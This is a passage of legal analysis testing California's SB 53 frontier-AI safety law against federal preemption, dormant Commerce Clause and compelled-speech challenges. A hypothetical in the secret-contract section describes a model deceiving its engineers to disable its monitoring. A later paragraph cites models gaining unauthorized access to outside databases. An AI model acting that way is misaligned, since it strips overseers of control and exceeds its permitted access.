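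The FTC's proposal treats disclosure as a solution. The law firm Steptoe read it as allowing companies to satisfy both Section 5 and a law like Colorado's if they tell users clearly and persistently that the model puts compliance with state law first. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes that the commission could still argue that such laws obstruct Section 5 by pressing developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This argument might work against a law on discriminatory outputs, but it would be weak against SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk targets the same wrong as Section 5 and its whistleblower chapter does not concern outputs.

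### The Federal Communications Commission's missing authority

In theory, the FCC's assignment is a greater threat to the transparency chapter, because the agency is supposed to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the FCC has been waiting for the Commerce Department's overdue list, and there is no sign that it has started considering the standard.

If the FCC tries to override the California law, it will need a statute to rely on, and Trump did not name one. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency could not regulate even broadband providers as telecommunications carriers. A company that trains AI models and offers them over the internet is even further from what the FCC has traditionally regulated.

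In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit also held that the FCC cannot block state rules that it lacks the authority to impose itself. Internet providers had argued that the FCC's decision to deregulate broadband preempted California's net neutrality law, which requires them to treat all internet traffic equally. The court disagreed because the FCC, by reclassifying broadband, had given up its power to impose such rules. Federal trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The FCC therefore could not preempt SB 53's disclosure duties by announcing that AI developers should be free of them, and it has no evident power over those developers' firing decisions.

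### Voluntary federal reviews of new models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a federal role in frontier AI safety (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency is to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

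The White House said it finished the framework for these reviews by its early August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). As of September 10, it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed on the framework said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

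A voluntary program of this kind provides little basis for preempting SB 53. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court said that preemption requires a federal law that restricts private parties or gives them rights. Executive Order 14409 does neither. Trump wrote that the section on reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, and that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

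The best contrary precedent is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal safety regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of crash protection, and the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a carmaker liable for choosing something other than airbags. Preserving choice can therefore be a federal purpose that states may not obstruct. But the regulators in *Geier* had issued a binding standard under a statute. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop an injured person's family from suing under state law. The exclusion of open models from the federal reviews looks much more like the Coast Guard's decision.

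An analysis published by Mondaq suggested that participation in federal review could become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, saw a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. However, political pressure does not preempt state law, and a developer can take part in a federal review while filing its reports with California.

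The federal government has gone beyond voluntary cooperation at least once. The state attorneys general cited an Anthropic statement about a federal directive to suspend access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a directive can override contrary state law if it rests on a statute. But SB 53 does not require a company to release a model or keep it available, so a suspension would not by itself remove any reporting duty.

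### The foreign affairs argument

The strongest precedent for overriding SB 53 without a federal statute is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down another California disclosure law by five votes to four. That law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose details of policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton had reached agreements with European governments that favored settling such claims through a voluntary international commission. The agreements did not say that they preempted state law, but the Court found that California undercut the President's diplomacy by forcing insurers to disclose.

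A challenger to SB 53 could draw a close parallel, since the federal government again prefers voluntary cooperation with companies and California again compels disclosure. Export controls on advanced chips already make frontier AI a subject of foreign policy. Published information about how a company secures its models might help a foreign intelligence service. The President would also find it harder to bargain with China or reassure allies if each state set its own rules for American developers.

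The Ninth Circuit went further than *Garamendi* in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012). It struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue insurers, even though it found no conflict with an international agreement. A challenger could therefore argue that SB 53 intrudes on foreign affairs even if the President has signed no relevant agreement.

California has good grounds for distinguishing both cases. The laws in those cases dealt with wrongs committed abroad, and in *Movsesian* the court objected that the state had taken a political position on a sensitive foreign question. SB 53 addresses dangers to people in California, applies to developers of any nationality, and allows redactions for national security. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court also described *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about presidents settling claims with foreign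 governments.

The first Trump administration made a similar argument when it sued California over an agreement linking the state's carbon market with Quebec's. In 2020 a federal judge in Sacramento rejected the claim that the agreement interfered with foreign policy. That agreement, made with a Canadian province, was much closer to diplomacy than SB 53 is.

The preemption argument would be stronger if the President signed an agreement with another government about frontier models, particularly one that required test results or incidents to be kept confidential. Such an agreement could override a conflicting duty to report to Cal OES or publish risk assessments. It would be less likely to affect the ban on retaliation unless it also covered what employees may disclose.

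### How SB 53 gives way to federal rules

The Legislature also wrote three provisions into SB 53 that reduce the chance of a conflict. Under Section 5(e), the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." The Supremacy Clause would produce the same result, but the wording supports a narrow ruling that removes only the conflicting duty.

Under Section 5(d), a duty in SB 53 gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a term in a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Constitution does not require this exception, since an ordinary procurement contract is not a federal statute. The administration could therefore weaken SB 53 without Congress by adding secrecy terms to its AI contracts. The word "strictly" suggests that the exception applies only when a developer cannot comply with both the contract and the act, which would limit this option. The contract must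 also be with the developer itself, so the exception would not obviously help a company whose model reaches an agency through a cloud provider.

The third provision, in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, lets Cal OES accept federal incident reporting in place of California's. The office must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and would violate SB 53 if it did not follow it. Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation if the standard stopped qualifying.

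It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated any standard, but it has few candidates. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for federal reporting of serious cyberattacks, but that reporting would not cover a model that deceives its own developer. The reviews under Executive Order 14409 concern access to models before release, not incidents. Even a suitable standard would replace only the incident reports. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and send Cal OES their internal-use summaries, and the whistleblower chapter would still apply in full.

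### A developer with a secret federal contract

Suppose a large frontier developer adapts one of its models for the Department of War under a contract with secrecy terms. While engineers use the model inside the company, it deceives them in order to switch off its monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. No one had set up a test to provoke this, so it is a critical safety incident. SB 53 would normally require a report to Cal OES within 15 days, but whether the developer must file one here depends on the contract.

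| Secrecy term | Must the developer report to Cal OES? |
|---|---|
| No disclosure of any incident outside the department | Probably not, because the two duties strictly conflict |
| No disclosure except where the law requires it | Yes |
| No disclosure of technical details | Yes, but it can leave those details out |
| No disclosure about the department's version, but the same fault appears in the commercial model | Yes, for the commercial model |

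The rest of the transparency chapter would still apply. The developer would have to publish its framework and, as far as security allowed, describe and justify any national security redactions. SB 53 has no similar requirement for an incident report that a company withholds because of a federal contract, so Cal OES might never learn that the report was missing.

An engineer who knew about the incident could tell the state, but the contract would complicate the engineer's protection because section 5(d) applies to the whole act. The developer might argue that its promise of secrecy overrides the ban on gagging employees, which is plausible if the contract requires the company to bind its staff to secrecy. The argument is a weaker defense for firing the engineer afterward, since a company can usually keep a promise of secrecy without punishing anyone. Only a contract term that required the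 punishment would strictly conflict with the ban on retaliation.

The engineer would be safer reporting to the Department of War. The department is a federal authority, and a contract term against disclosure outside the department would not forbid reporting to it, so the contract would not displace SB 53's protection. But if the danger came only from the department's own lawful use of the model, SB 53 would protect the engineer only for reporting a violation of the transparency chapter, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

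## The argument that the law burdens interstate commerce

A challenger can argue that SB 53 violates the dormant Commerce Clause without pointing to any federal statute. This suits an administration that has no AI statute to enforce, although it is unclear whether the United States may bring such a claim. Lawyers make three different claims under the doctrine:

- The state discriminates against businesses from other states.
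- The state controls conduct outside its borders.
- The state treats all businesses alike, but the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

The third claim relies on the *Pike* test, which comes from a 1970 Supreme Court case. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced the grower to build a $200,000 packing plant there. The order did not mention out-of-state businesses, but in practice it kept packing work in Arizona, and the Court struck it down.

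A state law is easiest to defeat by showing that it discriminates against out-of-state businesses, but that argument is the least useful one against AI laws. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state businesses differently. The other two claims depend heavily on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's restrictions on pork sales.

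### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around. The ban applies wherever the pigs were raised, and almost all of California's pork comes from outside the state. Two farm groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent and require at least $290 million in new capital. The Biden administration supported the groups, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

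The groups conceded that California had not discriminated. They argued instead that a state may almost never pass a law whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch explained that the earlier cases behind it concerned price rules for milk, liquor and beer, which states had used to take away out-of-state sellers' competitive advantages. He added that "many (maybe most)" state laws, including tax and environmental laws, influence behavior in other states.

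The Court left open the possibility that a state might go too far if it directly regulated transactions in other states by people with no connection to it. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court had struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers that did something similar.

The justices disagreed much more about the *Pike* test. Two questions divided them, and the producers needed a favorable answer to both.

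| Justices | Could courts weigh the law's costs against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Six justices thought courts could weigh the burdens against the benefits, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices held both views. The *Pike* test remains in force, and a challenger with better facts could win a fifth vote.

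Justice Barrett's vote is the hardest to predict in a case about SB 53. She thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objection to cruelty. SB 53 is meant to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts routinely compare with money, so Barrett might be willing to apply the test. The challenger would still have to prove that the burden was substantial and clearly outweighed the benefit.

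### Rulings since the pork case

Federal trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). The case concerned cardrooms, where customers play cards against each other. California denies a cardroom license to anyone who owns more than 1 percent of a casino-style gambling business, even a lawful one in Nevada. Cardroom owners brought all three commerce claims and lost on each. The court held that California was setting terms for doing business in the state, and that the effects elsewhere were incidental.

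Under *Flynt*, a challenger must show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a judge weighs that burden against the law's benefits. Higher costs for particular companies are not enough, because the doctrine protects the interstate market, not individual firms. The *Flynt* court also quoted another appeals court's 2023 observation that the Supreme Court had not struck down a law under *Pike* in more than 30 years.

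*Flynt* leaves challengers two arguments. One is that a state may create a substantial burden through "inconsistent regulation" of activities that are inherently national or need uniform rules. The other relies on two older Ninth Circuit decisions against California. *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015) held that the state could not require a royalty on an art sale in another state just because the seller lived in California. *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018) held that California could not dictate how companies treated medical waste after it had left the state. California argued in *Flynt* that both decisions were hard to reconcile with the pork ruling, but the judges declined to decide that question.

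The Ninth Circuit remains skeptical of this argument. In August 2026 it rejected a power company's challenge to Washington State's climate program, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Washington Carbon-Allowance Program Against Dormant Commerce Clause Challenge*. Washington gives free emission allowances for electricity that serves its own residents, but the company had to buy them for electricity it exported to other states. SB 53 makes no comparable distinction between Californians and outsiders.

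*Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025), a case about climate disclosures, is closer to SB 53 in subject. California requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Business groups, which expected the law to cover more than 10,000 companies, claimed that it regulated commerce outside California. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed that claim. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the judge found that the groups had not plausibly alleged a significant burden on interstate commerce, but let them try again with more facts.

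### The case against state AI laws

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), the writers of *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups. They accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, but say that only Congress should write rules for the national AI market.

The argument rests on how companies build and distribute models. A developer trains a model once and offers it nationwide. A pork producer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. If it blocks users in one state, they can easily get around the block. Once it releases an open model for download, it cannot control where people use it. The strictest state can therefore end up setting the rules for the whole country.

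Perault and Ramaswamy also object that disclosure laws reach decisions made elsewhere. A company in Seattle or Austin could have to publish information about safety practices that its staff designed and carried out entirely outside the regulating state. They argue that startups would suffer most because these companies have few lawyers, and that work on catastrophic risks might distract startups from more routine safety problems. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law as evidence that paperwork favors large companies. The study found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

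Other critics stress how much AI depends on a national market. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce far more than older products did, so the pork decision should not settle the matter. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of AI agents, which could stall while carrying out tasks across the internet if each state had its own rules on when an agent must identify itself. The administration's complaint about a patchwork of state rules relies on the same idea.

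Not all appeals courts read the pork decision as narrowly as the Ninth Circuit does. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, ruled against a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. But SB 53 does not set prices, unlike that law and the laws in the Supreme Court's milk and beer cases.

Four Supreme Court justices would have sent the Proposition 12 case back so that a lower court could consider whether the measure's burden on interstate commerce was excessive. Perault and Ramaswamy overstate their support on the Court when they write that these justices would have invalidated the measure.

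### The replies

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* traces the patchwork argument to the early internet. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York, so they would have had to obey it everywhere. Companies can now locate users and change features by state. In 2025 the Supreme Court recognized how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The essay concludes that variation between states is a normal result of federalism, and that a challenger needs concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively burdensome.

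That reply works well for a chatbot feature that a company can switch off in one state. It does not fully answer the point about training, since a company cannot change how a model was trained based on where each user lives. California's simpler answer is that SB 53 does not require developers to build their models differently. A company can train one model, publish one safety framework and offer the same product in every state.

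The concern about startups also applies only weakly to SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before Newsom signed it, and they took their main examples from an earlier version of New York's law, a California bill on automated decisions and Colorado's discrimination law. Training a model large enough to fall under SB 53 costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and the law does not cover a startup that makes small changes to someone else's model.

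a16z's *The Evidence Gap* describes *Pike* balancing as the hardest analytical problem in these cases. Thin evidence generally helps the state, because the challenger has to prove the burden. If a national standard would clearly be better, Congress can adopt one. Baker Botts points out that this is how the country got uniform rules for airlines and for emissions from new cars. Gorsuch gave the pork producers the same answer, noting that they had repeatedly failed to persuade Congress.

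### How much of a patchwork exists

Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026): California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (Senate Bill 315). Only California's is in force so far. The comparison below draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

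| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | Only for large developers | Only for large developers | Only for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
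| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Employee protection | Yes, for covered employees | None in the act itself | Yes, for covered employees |

The California, New York and Illinois laws differ but don't conflict, so a developer can obey all three. It can meet their reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. The required safety frameworks are similar enough that one document could serve for all three states, perhaps with short additions. Complying with all three laws does add work, because the developer must make duplicate filings with several agencies, give New York and Illinois ownership information, and undergo the independent audits that Illinois requires.

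In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring trucks to use a different type of mudguard from the kind used in other states. A truck could not have both types fitted in the same place, so a trucker who crossed the border might have to spend two to four hours changing them. Incident reporting doesn't create the same conflict, because a developer can send the same report to two states. A challenger would have a much better case if one state required models to refuse certain requests that another state required them to answer.

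The laws vary most in how they protect employees. Like California, Illinois requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. New York legislators left whistleblower protection out of the RAISE Act, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 covers many independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, but it generally requires workers to try to notify their employer before going to a public body.

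### The disclosure duties

A discrimination claim against the transparency chapter would almost certainly fail. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer, and several of the companies it covers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are based in California. The Court upheld the law in the pork case even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which weakens Perault and Ramaswamy's suggestion that large companies may welcome regulation that keeps out competitors from elsewhere.

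The claim about conduct outside the state is more serious because of how the Legislature defined a frontier developer. The definition has no geographic limit, unlike New York's RAISE Act, which, as first passed, covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Read literally, SB 53 covers a company that trains a large model in Texas and has no office, staff or customers in California. If California tried to fine that company for failing to publish a framework, the company could rely on the possibility that the Supreme Court left open in the pork case. It could also argue that the state had violated due process, which limits a state's power over people with no ties to it.

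This weakness would probably not invalidate the chapter. California courts presume that the Legislature did not intend state laws to apply to events outside California, so a judge could read SB 53 as covering only developers with a real connection to the state. Few companies would benefit from the argument, because a developer that sells a frontier model nationally will almost always have customers in California. OpenAI could not use it because it is based in San Francisco. It would have to report an incident at its data center in Texas, but that duty regulates a California company, which is very different from regulating the art sales in *Sam Francis*.

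Under the *Pike* test, the challenger would first have to show a substantial burden. The cost of writing frameworks and reports is probably small for companies that spend billions of dollars on models. The challenger would do better to argue that frontier AI is inherently national and needs uniform rules. In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument for gambling, partly because states have long regulated it, and California has no similar history with frontier AI. But the challenger would also have to show that state rules are inconsistent, and the comparison with New York and Illinois suggests that they are consistent so far.

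The challenger could ask the court to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws, as the Supreme Court did in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), one of the cases the pork producers relied on. If all 50 states copied SB 53 exactly, a developer would still publish one framework, although it might have to send each incident report to 50 agencies. That would be wasteful, but the developer could still sell its model in every state. That conclusion would change if states began to demand different safeguards or require their own approval before a release.

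If the challenger proved a substantial burden, California would point to the law's safety benefits. Courts usually accept a state's account of a law's benefits unless they are illusory. The challenger could reply that publishing information does not itself prevent a catastrophe, and that the benefit is hardly local because people in every state share it. Ziosi and colleagues describe serious incidents that have already occurred, including models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases, which makes the state's interest harder to dismiss. And California still has an interest in protecting its own residents even if other people also benefit.

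### Whether protecting an employee burdens commerce

The commerce argument is much weaker against the whistleblower chapter. Suppose a lab in San Francisco fires a safety engineer who works there and has warned the Attorney General about a dangerous model. SB 53 lets the engineer sue, but the lawsuit would not stop a product from crossing state lines, raise its price or favor a California competitor. The lab can still fire the engineer for legitimate, independent reasons.

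A challenger could point to two effects outside California. A company with one national confidentiality agreement would have to add an exception for insider reports, and an employee's warning to the state could delay a model's release across the country. The exception is a minor drafting change, of a kind employers already accept because states have different rules on noncompete agreements. SB 53 does not order a delay when an employee makes a report, so any delay would result from the reported danger or from a later decision by officials or the company.

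Congress can regulate employment under its power over interstate commerce, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1937 when it upheld federal protection for union members. But that power alone does not prevent states from regulating employment too. If it did, state minimum wage and workplace safety laws would be invalid.

In the pork case, Justice Kavanaugh worried that a state might ban goods made by workers in other states who earned less than $20 an hour. Such a state would use access to its market to control employment elsewhere. SB 53 does not do this, because a developer that retaliates against an employee may still sell its models in California.

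### Employees who work in another state

Remote work makes the question harder, because the whistleblower chapter does not specify where a covered employee must work. An engineer who lives and works in California should be protected even if the company is based elsewhere. It is less clear whether the law protects an engineer who works from home in Nevada for a San Francisco lab, reports a danger to California's Attorney General, and is fired by a manager in San Francisco.

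A court would first decide whether SB 53 covers this engineer. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law protected Oracle instructors from other states on full days they worked in California. But the court did not let them use California's unfair competition law to claim unpaid overtime for work in other states, even though Oracle had made the decision about their pay in California. The lab would argue that the Nevada engineer is in the same position. The engineer could answer that the pay violation in *Sullivan* took place where the instructors worked, whereas the retaliation here is the decision to fire, which the manager made in San Francisco. That argument is reasonable but might not succeed.

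If the court applied SB 53, the lab's constitutional defense would be weak because the employer, the firing decision and the official who received the warning are all in California. The lab could cite *Sam Francis*, where a seller's residence in California did not justify regulating a sale elsewhere. But California would be regulating what the company did at its headquarters in the state, and *Flynt* allows a state to regulate conduct within its borders even when that conduct has effects elsewhere.

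The result would probably change if the developer, the manager and the engineer were all in Seattle. Apart from the model's users in California, the engineer's email to the state's Attorney General would then be almost the only link between the firing and California. A judge would probably hold that SB 53 does not apply, and so would not decide the constitutional question. The engineer therefore could not count on SB 53 for protection when deciding whether to contact California.

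## The argument that the law compels speech

The First Amendment is a greater threat to SB 53's transparency chapter than the Commerce Clause is. In 2024 and 2026, the Ninth Circuit found parts of four California disclosure laws likely unconstitutional because they compelled speech. Developers, who hold the speech rights, could make the same claim against SB 53 in their own lawsuits or as a defense if the state tried to fine them.

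### How strictly courts review a required disclosure

Judges begin by classifying the speech, and the classification often decides the case.

| Standard | Kind of required speech | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual and uncontroversial commercial information | The duty reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
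| Strict scrutiny | Most noncommercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit also includes some disclosures that inform people about products they might buy. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court held that Oregon's required reports on drug prices were commercial speech, but it did not decide whether *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny applied.

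The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, because it described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no medical license. Although the disclosure was a plain fact about the centers, the Court found that the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and had imposed too heavy a burden. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

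Two Ninth Circuit decisions about product warnings help show what "uncontroversial" means. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the court let Berkeley require cell phone sellers to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. It held that *Zauderer* covers disclosures that protect public health, not only those that prevent deception. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether the chemical causes cancer.

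Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But a developer that considers the risk from its model negligible can publish that conclusion, because SB 53 does not dictate a warning.

### The two decisions from 2024

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued. In 2023, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024.

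The appeals court held that these parts of the reports were not commercial speech, because a company that defines hate speech or disinformation takes a position on a contested political question and does not merely tell customers its terms of service. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It found that the state could have required less, for example by asking whether a company moderated a category of speech without making it define the category. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed requirements.

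*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024, is closer to SB 53 because it concerned risk assessments. California had required businesses to assess how any online service that children were likely to use might harm those children, including through exposure to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risks they found. The state could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential.

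The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was also likely unconstitutional because it forced businesses to give opinions about which lawful content might harm children and pressured them to restrict that content. Confidentiality did not change this result, because the First Amendment can apply even when a company discloses information only to the government. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a second preliminary injunction to NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

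A challenger to SB 53 could draw three parallels to these cases. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it defines dangerous capabilities, much as the social media law did with hate speech. It also requires risk assessments, and some of the risks come from what a model might tell its users. Some of those assessments go to the state in confidence, as did the assessments in *NetChoice*.

California's best answer comes from *NetChoice*, where the judges wrote that a duty to measure and report certain other kinds of risk might not be a problem. They objected to the duty in that case because the risk was that children would see speech the state disliked. SB 53 concerns mass casualties and enormous property damage, and it excludes information that a model's users could already find elsewhere in a similar form. A challenger could still describe a model's advice on making a weapon as speech,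 but California has a far stronger reason to ask about that advice than about content that might upset a teenager.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

The business groups that lost their commerce claim against California's climate disclosure laws partly succeeded on their speech claim. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed some of the required disclosures but considered others likely unconstitutional, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

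The court allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain facts that matter to investors, and it held that the requirement likely satisfies intermediate scrutiny. The judges credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under similar requirements. But they rejected the state's argument that the reports would prevent misleading speech, because California had not produced enough evidence that such speech was a problem, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

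The court applied strict scrutiny to two other duties and found that both likely failed it. One was to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties, which the court considered too remote from a company's own business. The other was to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, which would require companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategies. The court called these "subjective ideological assessments." It suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

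The ruling is preliminary, and either side could ask the full court to rehear the appeal (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it, its reasoning would govern a speech challenge to SB 53. The outcome would then depend largely on whether a judge sees a risk assessment as a factual account of a company's own tests or as a speculative prediction about society.

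### xAI's challenge to the training data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the speech case that bears most directly on AI developers. It concerns Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a separate California law that took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

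xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three constitutional claims:

- **Compelled speech.** AB 2013 forces developers to publish particular content, so strict scrutiny should apply. xAI also saw discrimination by viewpoint in the law's exemptions for models used in security, aircraft operation and national defense.
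- **Taking of property.** Details of the datasets are trade secrets, which lose their value on publication, and California offers no compensation.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or explain whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

xAI relied heavily on *X Corp.* and *NIFLA*. It overstated *NIFLA*, however, by describing the case as one in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny. The Court found that the notice about state services failed even intermediate scrutiny, so it had no need to apply the stricter test.

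Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning on speech. He classified the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He also rejected the claim that California wanted to influence the models' viewpoints, noting that xAI's evidence came from a labor federation's argument for the bill, not the statute. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not that it was likely to win.

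Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer* partly because the Supreme Court has mostly applied *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit had already applied *Zauderer* to a health and safety disclosure. If the appeals court corrects him, SB 53 will be easier to defend.

xAI's other claims failed mainly for lack of detail. The company had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals," as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. On vagueness, he noted that the statute lists the required topics and that xAI had used the word "dataset" in its own complaint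 without difficulty. A developer with better evidence might therefore do better, against AB 2013 or against SB 53.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took the case to the Ninth Circuit. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient standard than the one Bernal applied. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free speech organization's brief, which also favors relaxed review for accurate information about commercial products. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported California in the appeal, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low."

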